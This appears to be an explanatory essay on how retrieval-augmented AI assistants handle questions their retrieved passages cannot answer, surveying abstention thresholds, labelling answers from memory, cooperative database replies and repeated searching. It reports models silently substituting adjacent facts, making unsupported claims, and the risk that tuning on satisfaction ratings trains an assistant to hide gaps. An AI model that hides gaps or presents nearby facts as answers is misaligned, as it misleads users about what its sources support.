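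The regression learns b, w₁ and w₂ from graded answers. The system releases the draft only if f is above a threshold θ. If both weights are positive, sufficient context lowers the confidence that the model needs by w₂/w₁. Suppose, for illustration, that b = −2, w₁ = 4, w₂ = 1 and θ = 0.5. The model then needs a confidence above 0.25 when the context is sufficient and above 0.5 when it is insufficient, so a model that is sure of a fact can still answer without support from the passages.

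The developer chooses θ, so this is a practical version of the threshold rule for weighing wrong answers against refusals. Raising θ reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but also reduces errors among the answers it gives. Because the component is separate from the model, it also avoids the side effects that training the model to abstain can cause.

Compared with a filter that used confidence alone, the method increased the share of released answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The largest gain, more than 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA when the filter was at its strictest. Gemini gained more than 5% on the same questions when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue because the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and its confidence alone already identified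 most of the errors that the system could predict. The label is therefore a useful addition for models that are already fairly accurate, but it does not make up for low accuracy.

The method also relies most on confidence when the context is insufficient, which may be when confidence is least reliable. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They scored this confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. On a set of English questions, the score was 0.026 when one of ten passages contained the answer, 0.192 when none did, and 0.127 when the model was given no passages. Unhelpful passages therefore made the model's confidence less accurate than it was with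 no passages at all.

One remedy is to remove the passages and ask again. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) notes that a system able to recognise unhelpful documents can fall back on answering without them. Zhou and colleagues built on this idea with a system that uses the model's uncertainty, and how it changes, to decide whether to answer with the passages, answer without them, or decline. This improved overall answer quality, although they still regard estimating a model's uncertainty in this setting as an open problem. It is also hard to find out what a model knows. The usual method is to sample its answers without passages, but *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) acknowledges that the result can vary with the wording of the prompt.

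*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) points out that Joren and colleagues did not study misleading passages or compare different abstention policies under the same conditions. A false passage can still count as sufficient, and the formula then lowers the confidence required for the model to repeat the error.

### Labelling answers that come from memory

The main objection to answering anyway is that readers will think the answer came from the documents. Itai and colleagues note that users of these assistants expect answers grounded in the retrieved evidence, and Do Rosario and colleagues base their case for declining mainly on this expectation. The accuracy figures above do not resolve this objection, because a correct answer can still mislead readers about its source.

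Supporters can reply that the assistant should label answers it gives from memory. It might write, "The documents I found don't name the team Kaepernick played for. From general knowledge, it was the San Francisco 49ers." The reader gets an answer and learns that the documents don't support it. The sentence from memory should carry no citation, because a link to a page about Kaepernick that doesn't name the team would falsely suggest that the page supports the answer.

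Joren and colleagues' system already checks whether the context is sufficient, so a program could add a notice whenever the check finds it insufficient and the system answers anyway. The model would not have to work out where its answer came from. FLAMe, which makes that check, was slightly less accurate than Gemini, which scored 93%, so it would put the notice on some answers that the passages support and leave it off some that they don't. Answers that combine passages and memory are also harder to label. In the *Married... with Children* case, the passages supplied the actress and memory supplied the role, so the assistant would have to mark only the role as coming from memory, rather than put one notice on the whole reply.

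Labelling an answer as unsupported could also let the assistant answer when it is less sure, because readers could check the answer before acting and a mistake would do less harm. But this only works if readers notice the label and take it seriously. Joren and colleagues, Do and colleagues and Itai and colleagues all graded the answers themselves and did not test how readers responded, so their results don't show whether labels work. Labels may be even less effective when the reader is another program. Thakur and colleagues warn that AI agents may not notice when an answer lacks support, whereas a person who has just seen copper horse armour in the game knows that it exists.

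Labelling an answer as general knowledge also doesn't make it more likely to be right. Models are reliable on well-known public facts such as Kaepernick's team, so a labelled answer there is clearly more useful than a refusal. For the customer with the faulty laptop, a model may be able to give the usual length of a laptop guarantee, but if the shop's returns policy wasn't in its training data, it can't recall the shop's rule. "From general knowledge, you have twelve months" would identify its source correctly and could still send the customer back to the shop too late.

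## The case for naming the gap and offering the nearest information

An assistant that lacks the answer can say so and offer the nearest information it has. In the case of the faulty laptop, this disclosed alternative could be the rule for online orders. Supporters argue that the customer learns the question is still open, as with abstention, and also gets a true fact that might help. The idea is much older than language models. Researchers who built question-answering programs for databases worked on it from the 1970s, because users often asked reasonable questions that had no match in the database, and the program would print "none".

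### Why a correct "none" can mislead

Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) showed how a true answer of this kind can leave someone with a false belief. In an invented but typical exchange, a user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the program returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed the course and gets "no", then asks how many people passed and gets "zero". Only then does the user ask whether the course ran that spring, which it did not. Every reply was correct, but after the first one the user could reasonably have concluded that the whole class had passed. Kaplan called this "stonewalling".

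The explanation starts from the conversational convention that people ask a question only if they think more than one answer is possible. Someone who knew that CIS500 had not run would know that nobody had failed it, and would not ask who had. The question therefore reveals a belief that the course ran. Kaplan defines a presumption as a proposition that follows from every direct answer to a question except one. Any list of failing students implies that the course ran, so the exception here is "none". If the presumption is false, "none" is the correct answer, but a user who is told only that will go on believing that the course ran. Kaplan concluded that a cooperative reply should correct the belief.

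A presupposition is stricter, because it follows from every direct answer. For example, any direct answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John has lessons.

### How CO-OP found the part that failed

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, made these corrections without any special knowledge of the subject. It turned each question into a graph in which the nodes were sets of things and the links were relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" becomes a chain of four sets:

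students – Fs – courses – Linguistics

If the full query found matches, CO-OP printed them and stopped. If it found none, CO-OP ran every smaller connected piece of the chain as a separate query: the four single sets, the three neighbouring pairs and the two runs of three. Suppose the database contains students, Fs and courses, but no linguistics courses. The query for "linguistics courses" finds nothing, so the larger query for "Fs in linguistics courses" finds nothing either. CO-OP reported the smallest piece that failed, because that failure explains the larger ones. The user would read "I don't know of any linguistics courses" and could stop asking about grades in them.

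Kaplan connected CO-OP to a working database of research projects and sponsors at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. In the sample session, an imaginary head of a computer science department who is looking for research money asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replies that it knows of no projects in mass storage, so there is no point in looking for their sponsors.

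Later the department head asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. CO-OP finds no matches and no false presumption to correct. It reports that it found nothing, adds, "But you might be interested in anything that Nasa Headquarters sponsors", and prints the list. The department head finds nothing very promising in the list but decides to contact NASA Headquarters anyway. Kaplan called CO-OP's reply a suggestive response, as opposed to the corrective response about mass storage, and it has the form of a disclosed alternative.

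### Relaxing the question

CO-OP produced its broader list by removing one condition, the field of research. By the early 1990s, a group at the University of Maryland had a general method for loosening failed queries. *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, by Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, calls this relaxation and describes three ways to do it. A program can replace a specific relation with a more general one, do the same with a specific term, or drop a link that requires two conditions to hold of the same thing.

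Their example is a query about mailing an invitation from Terry to 34 Cherry Lane. The system has one rule that mailing something to an address is a way to communicate with whoever lives there, and another that telling someone in person is also a way to communicate. When the mail query fails, the system broadens it to any way Terry can communicate the invitation to the person at 34 Cherry Lane, which can return an answer that the word "mail" had excluded.

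Relaxation only finds the related answers. A program that printed them without saying it had changed the query would be making a silent substitution, so it still needs the sentence that CO-OP put before its list.

### Taking the laptop question apart

The customer wants the time limit in a rule that covers both shop purchases and faulty goods. CO-OP's test would check each part of that request separately against the passage about online orders.

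| Part of the question | Does the passage contain it? |
|---|---|
| A time limit for returning goods | Yes |
| A time limit for goods bought in a shop | No |
| A time limit specific to faulty goods | No |
| A time limit for faulty goods bought in a shop | No |

The last row fails because the two rows above it fail, so a good reply would name those two: "I can't find a returns rule for shop purchases, or one specifically for faulty goods." This is more useful than repeating the whole question, because the customer learns that asking again without the word "faulty" won't help.

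The assistant can then find an alternative by relaxing the question's conditions. Replacing "bought in a shop" with "bought in any way", and "faulty goods" with "any goods", leads to the 30 days for online orders. The assistant could also stop requiring a single rule to meet both conditions. This would help if the search had found one page on returning unwanted goods to a shop and another on faulty goods ordered online. Neither page covers a faulty item from a shop, but each meets one of the conditions, so the assistant could offer both.

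The database methods don't transfer perfectly to AI assistants. CO-OP could detect a failed query because the result was empty, but a semantic search always returns something, so the assistant has to notice the failure itself. CO-OP could also query the whole database, while an assistant reads only a few passages. The assistant can therefore honestly say that it can't find a rule, but saying that there is no rule would be another unsupported answer.

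*S2G-RAG* (2026) includes a step much like Kaplan's test. A language model judges whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the model must list each missing fact with a type, such as a birthplace, and a short description, and avoid vague entries like "need more information".

Even a correct relaxation helps some people much more than others. The department head could take money for a different kind of research, and Terry could deliver the invitation in person. But the laptop customer can't change where they bought the laptop. The relaxed condition is a fact about their situation, not a preference, so the 30-day rule does little for them.

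*Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation* (Cheikes and Webber, 1989) gives an example of a better alternative for someone in that position. A user writes that a laser printer is down and asks for Ira's office phone number. The reply says that Ira is not in the office and that the user should call Dawn, who may be able to fix the printer or can page Ira. This reply omits Ira's number but does more to help the user get the printer fixed than the number would have. For the laptop customer, the nearest useful information may well be the shop's phone number, but a search for passages similar to the question would probably rank it far below the online returns policy.

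### How much the alternative has to be worth

Under the scoring rule in the case for declining, a direct answer has an expected score of p(1 + c) − c, where p is the chance that it is right and c is the penalty if it is wrong. If a disclosed alternative is worth v points to the user, that score has to beat v and not just the 0 for abstaining:

p(1 + c) − c > v

p > (v + c) / (1 + c)

| Worth of the alternative, v | Threshold if c = 1 | Threshold if c = 3 |
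|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

With c = 3, an assistant that is 78% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.12, so it should answer if the only other choice is silence. If it has an alternative worth v = 0.2, it should offer that instead. When the assistant is not sure enough to answer, it should offer the alternative if v is above 0 and decline otherwise.

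Nothing guarantees that v is positive, because some people may take the alternative for the answer. Let b be its worth to a customer who understands it, and let m be the share of customers who don't. Those customers will act as if the assistant had guessed "30 days". If r is the chance that the shop's limit really is 30 days, they score r(1 + c) − c on average, so:

v = (1 − m)b + m[r(1 + c) − c]

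Suppose b = 0.3 and c = 3. If the shop's limit is certainly different, r is 0, and the alternative does more harm than good once about 9% of customers misread it. For it to be worth at least 0.2, no more than 3% can misread it. If there is a 60% chance that the shop has the same limit, the alternative stays worthwhile until a third of customers misread it. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much a small rate of misreading matters when mistakes do a lot of harm.

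### Partial answers from language models

A question with several parts is the simplest case for language models, because the documents may fully answer some parts and not address the others. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with five three-part questions. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. Each question came with six sets of reference material, most of which covered only one or two parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered each of the 30 combinations five times.

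With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part. Claude's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. Llama also began to withhold 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude withheld none. This suggests that a simple instruction can be enough to keep a model from going beyond its material.

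The remaining errors were subtler. For example, the material would say that most programmes require a score of 6.5, and the model would answer that the required score is 6.5. An assistant makes the same mistake when it drops the word "online" from the 30-day rule. Mohammadi's first automatic judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, found unsupported additions in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The test is small, and one person wrote all the cases. It also counts silence about an uncovered part as correct, so the good scores don't show that the models named the gap.

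Other tests treat explanations similarly. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, count both a bare "I don't know" and an explanation of why the question has no answer as abstention. One exception is a recent shared task in language technology, which had a separate category for partially answerable questions, where models have to give the information available and acknowledge what is missing. According to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a report from one of the entrants, 47 of the 507 questions were of this type.

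Models can also give a less specific answer instead of relaxing the question. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, developed a method for long texts such as biographies. The model writes a draft, splits it into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, it writes several vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. It then reassembles the text. A model that is unsure of the day Amelia Earhart was born could still give the year. Across five models and two sets of questions, this balanced errors against retained information better than deleting the doubtful claims, by up to 35.61% on a measure that covers all thresholds. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and detail on short factual questions.

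This works when a vaguer answer still answers the question. In the laptop example, the vaguest true statement available is that the retailer has time limits for some returns, which does not answer the question.

Showing a model evidence that nearly answers the question is also risky. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on which disease a drug treats, using pages that named only the broader family of diseases. One such page states that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, when the answer is a specific inherited form of it. The models' abstention rate was 13.8 percentage points lower with these pages than with pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its family, after adjusting for how the models did on each question without a page. About half of the extra answers were wrong. Instructing the models to choose "Not enough information to tell"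 in such cases did not solve the problem.

The best reply would have been that the drug treats some form of hyperlipidemia but the page does not specify which. The main test was multiple choice and didn't offer that answer, so it can't show how often the models would have given it. It does show that a nearby fact can lead a model to guess, and a system built to offer nearby facts will give its model many of them.

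### Correcting a question and redirecting the user

CO-OP's corrective responses depend on finding a false belief behind the question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested how well models do this on questions about health, science and general knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were 2% to 11% more accurate than those that don't, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions.

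Developers can make models check every question for false assumptions, but *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak verification makes models worse at answering questions in general. Kaplan avoided most of this harm by testing presumptions only after a query had failed. An assistant could similarly look for the failing part of a question only after judging the passages insufficient.

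*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader skill, which is helping users achieve their goal when doing what they literally asked would not. It draws on the same line of research as Kaplan and contains 8,115 requests for help with an ill-chosen method, such as how to drive a screw with a hammer. A cooperative reply explains the problem and suggests a screwdriver. The table compares people with five recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 102 everyday cases the team collected by hand.

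| What the reply did | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Included a solution to the real problem | 95% | 48–63% |
| Made that solution the main point | 82% | 29–36% |
| Identified the misconception | 79% | 45–52% |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the team looked for exchanges in which the misconception was evident. When the models chose between two written responses to these cases, they picked the one that addressed the real problem 64% to 79% of the time. Telling them the user's actual goal improved their own replies, but most of them still did worse than people. They seem to answer the literal request partly out of habit and partly because they have some difficulty identifying the real problem.

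### How people respond to an explained refusal

Naming the gap is supposed to make a refusal easier to accept. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people in the United States, who each rated 18 replies to general questions. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals either gave no reason or gave a short one, such as that the system had not found enough relevant information.

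In the study, giving a reason for a refusal helped more when refusals were rare. It raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were twice as common, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance. The reasons were a few words long and came with no alternative, so the study did not test offering the nearest information, which supporters also recommend.

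The participants also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Refusals did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate, which is evidence against the hope that people will believe an assistant more if it admits what it doesn't know.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested alternatives to a flat refusal, although only for requests that a model might refuse for safety reasons. They showed 480 people several kinds of reply. One openly declined and then offered related information, much like a disclosed alternative. Another gave vague general information with no sign that anything was being withheld. People preferred the vague reply, which cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

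A company that tuned its assistant on customer ratings could therefore train it to hide the gap. Customers who rate a reply right after reading it don't yet know whether it answered their question. The laptop customer would find out when trying to return the laptop. Satisfaction scores are a poor way to choose between disclosing the gap and silently substituting nearby information, so developers need to measure what people believe after reading each kind of reply.

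### Keeping the alternative honest and useful

A disclosed alternative is longer than either an answer or a refusal, and an assistant that added every nearby fact would bury the admission that its sources don't answer the question. Cheikes and Webber proposed that a system should first collect everything it could usefully include, then rate the items and drop some of them, partly to avoid a long reply. They thought that correcting a misconception could matter more than answering the question. By that standard, the reply has to state the gap but should include an alternative only if it is useful enough to justify the added length, and one alternative is usually enough.

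Some people will skip even a short disclaimer. Experiments on whether readers notice a substitution could measure how many, but the wording can reduce the harm. For example, an AI could reply, "I can't find the rule for shop purchases. For online orders, the limit is 30 days." This puts the gap first and keeps the condition in the same sentence as the number. If the reply opens with "30 days" and explains two sentences later that this is for online orders, a hurried customer will leave with the wrong limit.

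A customer who reads every word may still anchor on the number, shifting their own estimate towards it. They know 30 days is the online limit, but it is the only figure they have, so a visit to the shop in three weeks feels safe. No disclaimer fully prevents this, because the customer has understood the reply correctly.

One remedy is to offer the alternative answer before giving it. *I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied assistants that explain why a document can't answer a question and then suggest a related question that it can. The user chooses whether to hear that answer or ask something else. Customers who have to agree to a question about online orders are less likely to forget that the answer is about online orders, though this adds a step. The models tested were bad at finding a suitable question. GPT-4 succeeded in 26% of cases, and most failures across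 the models repeated or reworded the original question. Those results are old, and current models may do much better.

The assistant should also leave out alternatives that the user has already ruled out. Gaasterland and colleagues let users store such limits in the system, so that a traveller who refuses to pass through Kennedy airport never gets a route through it. The laptop customer said they bought the laptop in a shop. Unless the online rule is evidence of the shop's rule, the better reply names the gap and gives the shop's phone number. If the assistant has no phone number, it should give the 30 days only when the figure is more likely to help the customer than mislead them. With the price of a laptop at stake, a plain "I can't find it" may be better.

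## The case for searching again before deciding

An assistant that declines, answers from memory or offers the nearest information may have stopped searching too soon. The laptop customer asked about a "faulty" laptop from a "shop", but the retailer's rule might be on a page headed "Defective items: in-store purchases", which a second query in those words could find. On this view, one failed query is only weak evidence that the answer is missing, so the assistant should try other queries before it falls back on any of those three responses.

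*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying how companies' AI agents must behave, limits what an agent can conclude when a search returns nothing. If a database of facilities times out, the agent must not conclude that a facility has no capacity. Even when a lookup works, finding nothing proves that an item doesn't exist only if the source would have listed it.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out how far each failure should lower an agent's hopes. Let p be the chance that the records contain the missing information, and let α be the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

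q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the information exists, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, for any reason. The table uses p = 0.8 and α = 0.5 as illustrative values.

| Failed searches | Chance that the answer is there | Chance that the next search finds it |
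|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

The answer is probably still there after one failed search but probably not after four. If a correct answer is again worth 1 point and each search subtracts s points, the assistant should search again while q(k) is above s. With s = 0.15, it stops after four failures. If it already has a disclosed alternative worth v points, finding the answer adds only 1 − v, so it should search again only while q(k)(1 − v) is above s. With v = 0.5 and the same s, it stops after two failures.

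The formula assumes that each search has an independent chance of success and that the agent knows when it has succeeded. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold here. The same query will usually return the same passages, so the agent has to reword it. The agent may also mistake a passage about something nearby for an answer and stop searching with the wrong information.

### Google's sufficient-context agent

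In June 2026 Google released a preview of a system that keeps searching until it judges the evidence complete. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) explains it with the example of a doctor who asks for a knee surgery patient's discharge medications and dietary restrictions, and whether the patient had any allergic reactions during the stay.

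A planning model selects pharmacy, nutrition and clinical records to search. Another model breaks the request into short queries, and the system runs them all at once. It finds the medications and the diet, but the most obvious files don't mention allergies.

A checker, the "sufficient context agent", then reads the question, the retrieved passages and a rough draft of the answer. It checks whether the passages are enough to answer every part of the question and lists what is missing. Here it reports that the system has found nothing about allergies and should search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The query-writing model sends a query for "rashes", which finds the information in files the system had passed over. The checker looks at everything again, and a final model writes the reply.

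Like Kaplan's CO-OP program, Google's system identifies which part of a question failed, but it turns that part into the next query instead of reporting it to the user. This avoids the main weakness of simply trying again, because the new query is changed to target what is missing.

Rashtchian and Juan tested the system on 824 questions that require several facts. For example, to determine which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer, the system has to identify *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers* before it can look up their running times. When the system also had to choose among four document collections, it answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, as graded by a language model. It was nearly as accurate as when it searched only the right collection, and took about as long.

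Google is describing its own product, and every question in the test had a reference answer, so searching again could only help. Rashtchian and Juan acknowledge that "I don't have enough information" is sometimes the right reply, but they report no test of whether the system gives it at the right time. In the patient example, the allergy record exists. If it didn't, the system should tell the doctor only that the notes don't mention a reaction, since the staff might have failed to record one.

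### Deciding when to stop

A system that can search repeatedly needs a rule for when to stop. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a rule with separate conditions for success and failure. The system labels each retrieved document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and keeps all of them in a running record. The irrelevant ones are useful because they show which searches have already failed. After each round, a language model lists any gaps or contradictions in the record and writes a new query to address them.

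The system stops early and answers if the record is sufficient and the supporting documents fit together. Otherwise it keeps searching, up to a fixed number of rounds, and then makes a last assessment. It abstains if important parts of the question still lack support, the newest documents are mostly unhelpful, and the same dead ends keep recurring.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 2,000 questions from each of five collections. Going from five rounds to six changed accuracy little. It rose from 60.8% to 61.0% on HotpotQA and fell from 65.1% to 64.5% on another set of multi-step questions. The results support a limit of about five rounds on these tests, but they don't show whether the system abstains on the right questions, because only the answers were scored.

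*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) defines "sufficient" more precisely. It turns each question into a list of claims, one for each fact the answer needs, and stops the search only when every claim has a retrieved sentence that supports it. An agent that chose for itself when to stop had left at least one claim unsupported on 511 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Making it continue for up to eight rounds raised its accuracy on those questions from 16.2% to 32.3%.

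Most of the gain came from questions where the extra searches found the missing facts. Accuracy rose by 26.2 percentage points on those and by 2.7 points on the rest. Always searching for all eight rounds gave 31.1% accuracy, slightly worse than stopping when the evidence was complete. The claims in this test came from the dataset's notes on which facts mattered, but claims a model generated from the question alone worked nearly as well.

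Those searches were easier because the evidence was always somewhere in a small pool of text. When Roh and Han moved a smaller agent from such pools to the whole of Wikipedia, the share of questions for which it found support for every claim fell from 67.6% to 6.4%. An assistant searching a large collection will therefore often reach its search limit before it has found all the evidence it needs.

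Longer searches also give the agent more text to misread. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that useful evidence often appears early and that agents then keep searching with little benefit. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), another study of long searches, only 22.8% of failures came from never retrieving the decisive evidence. In the rest, the main error was in how the agent handled what it had found, which more searching can't fix.

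### The effect of searching on abstention

The strongest evidence against continued searching comes from questions that have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about unknown facts, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the state or the country). The team matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and wording.

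Each model answered with and without a search tool, which it could use up to ten times. The team measured accuracy on the answerable questions and how often the model abstained on the unanswerable ones. A reply that gave partial information without committing to an answer also counted as abstention, so an answer to a nearby question, labeled as such, would count too. The table shows four of the models.

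| Model | Correct when answerable, without search | With search | Abstained when unanswerable, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |

Across all nine models, search raised average accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%. Xie and colleagues report that average abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, although their figures for the individual models average 53.6% before searching. Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for more than half of this drop. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so the harm was small for most models. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, searching was worthwhile on average unless about two-thirds or more of the questions were unanswerable.

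That comparison is between searching and not searching at all, but an assistant considering another search already has the benefit of the first. When the team varied the number of searches o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, the first search brought a large gain in accuracy. Accuracy stopped improving at around seven searches, while abstention on unanswerable questions kept falling. A limit of a few searches would have kept most of the accuracy gain.

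Xie and colleagues also sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question couldn't be answered, for example by stating that a fact was unknown. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every document indicated that there was none. The second group of questions may simply be easier to recognise as unanswerable, so the documents may not explain the whole difference.

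Such documents are rare, because people seldom write pages about what isn't known. They made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. The team added ten artificial ones to the collection for every question, but average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low or ordinary ones outnumbered them. Putting examples of good abstention in the prompt worked better. It raised abstention to 63.4% but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

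The search tool could also report a failure. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to 557 questions from a collection and replaced the usual search results with a message that the search had found nothing reliable. The average abstention rate for two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. Adding a warning above the usual passages, instead of replacing them, had almost no effect on the two of these models tested this way.

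The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory despite the message, abstaining only 3.2% of the time. They were right on 39% of the questions and gave wrong or hedged answers on about 43%. The message was always accurate because Chandradevan and colleagues told the tool when the answer was missing. A real search tool would have to detect that itself.

### Early guesses and questions settled too soon

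Repeated searching also gives an assistant time to commit to a wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected wrong answers that four open models had given from memory, and put each one back into the conversation as an earlier claim. In one version, the assistant had said "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked for confirmation. The models then read passages that were probably on the right topic but did not contain the answer. The table shows how each version changed abstention compared with no earlier claim.

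| Model | Assistant stated the answer | User insisted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 points | −1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 points | +41.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 points | +21.1 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |

Gemma declined 383 of these questions when there was no earlier claim. When the assistant had already stated a wrong answer confidently, Gemma repeated it on 160 of those 383. Nemotron hardly ever abstained in any version. The increases in the last column may partly reflect the request itself, since a reply of "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining.

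An assistant that tells the laptop customer "30 days" and then searches again could therefore be less likely to say that it has found no rule for shops. It is safer to search before answering. A confident draft might similarly bias Google's checker, which reads a draft before deciding whether to continue, but Pagadala and colleagues did not test this.

They also found that an agent can keep searching even when it already has what it needs. In a separate test with search tools, they gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start. In 19 of 51 runs, it still searched up to its limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

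The opposite mistake is to treat part of a question as settled before finding evidence for it. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a checklist of sub-questions and had it search until none remained open. One test question was who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. Without the checklist, the agent fixed on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and searched for Nell's wife. With it, the agent searched for the wife of the publisher, Frederick Douglass, and found Helen Pitts Douglass. Both agents used the same search tools and documents, so the first failed because of what it searched for.

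On 1,000 questions that each require several facts, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%. The team also sorted the wrong answers by cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved a required passage | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including settling too early | 52 | 138 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Disagreement between scoring methods | 81 | 91 |

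The large fall in the first row is good evidence for searching again, but it overstates the improvement. If the agent with the checklist marked a sub-question as settled while a required passage was still missing, Wei and colleagues counted that as a reasoning error. The agent without a checklist didn't mark sub-questions as settled, so they usually counted the same mistake as a missing passage. If all 86 extra reasoning errors were of this kind, the number of wrong answers with a missing passage would have fallen only from 382 to 320.

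For the laptop question, a checklist would include the time limit for faulty goods bought in a shop. An agent that reads the policy for online purchases could mark that item as settled with "30 days" and stop searching. The checklist helps only if the agent compares the conditions in the passage with those in the question.

### When the searching has to end

Another search is most useful when the assistant can name a missing fact and has reason to think the collection contains it. The laptop question meets both conditions, since a retailer that sells laptops in shops almost certainly has a rule for faulty ones. Searching for "defective items bought in store" makes the customer wait a few seconds. If only the customer knows the missing detail, such as the country where they bought the laptop, the assistant should ask. It shouldn't search at all when the question is who will win a future World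 Cup.

A few well-directed searches may still find nothing, and the search limit doesn't determine what the assistant then writes. Dong and colleagues' system abstains, while the checklist system gives a partial answer and states which items lack support. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually answer from memory. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* allows an agent to abstain or pass the decision to a person, as long as it names the missing item. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows that choosing what to do without the answer can be harder after a long search. When its team removed the supporting documents, every model did worse with search than from memory alone.

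The extra searches can still improve the reply by showing how thoroughly the assistant has looked. After one query, it can say only that it hasn't found the rule, but if it reads every page of a small set of policies, it can tell the customer that the published policies give no time limit for faulty goods bought in a shop, and that they should ask the shop directly.

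## How often systems answer from an adjacent passage

In published tests, the share of answers that fit a neighbouring question instead of the one asked ranges from about 1 in 74 to more than 1 in 3. The tests differ in how closely the passages resemble the question, which model is used and what the researchers count. Many count every answer given when the sources lacked the right one, but only some of those answers fit a neighbouring question.

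Suppose the shop's actual limit for returning a faulty laptop is 14 days. The customer could get a wrong number in three ways:

| Fault | What the search found | What the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent substitution | Only the 30-day limit for online orders | "30 days" |
| Invention | Only the 30-day limit for online orders | "45 days", a figure in none of the documents |
| Ordinary error | The shop's 14-day limit | "40 days", a misreading |

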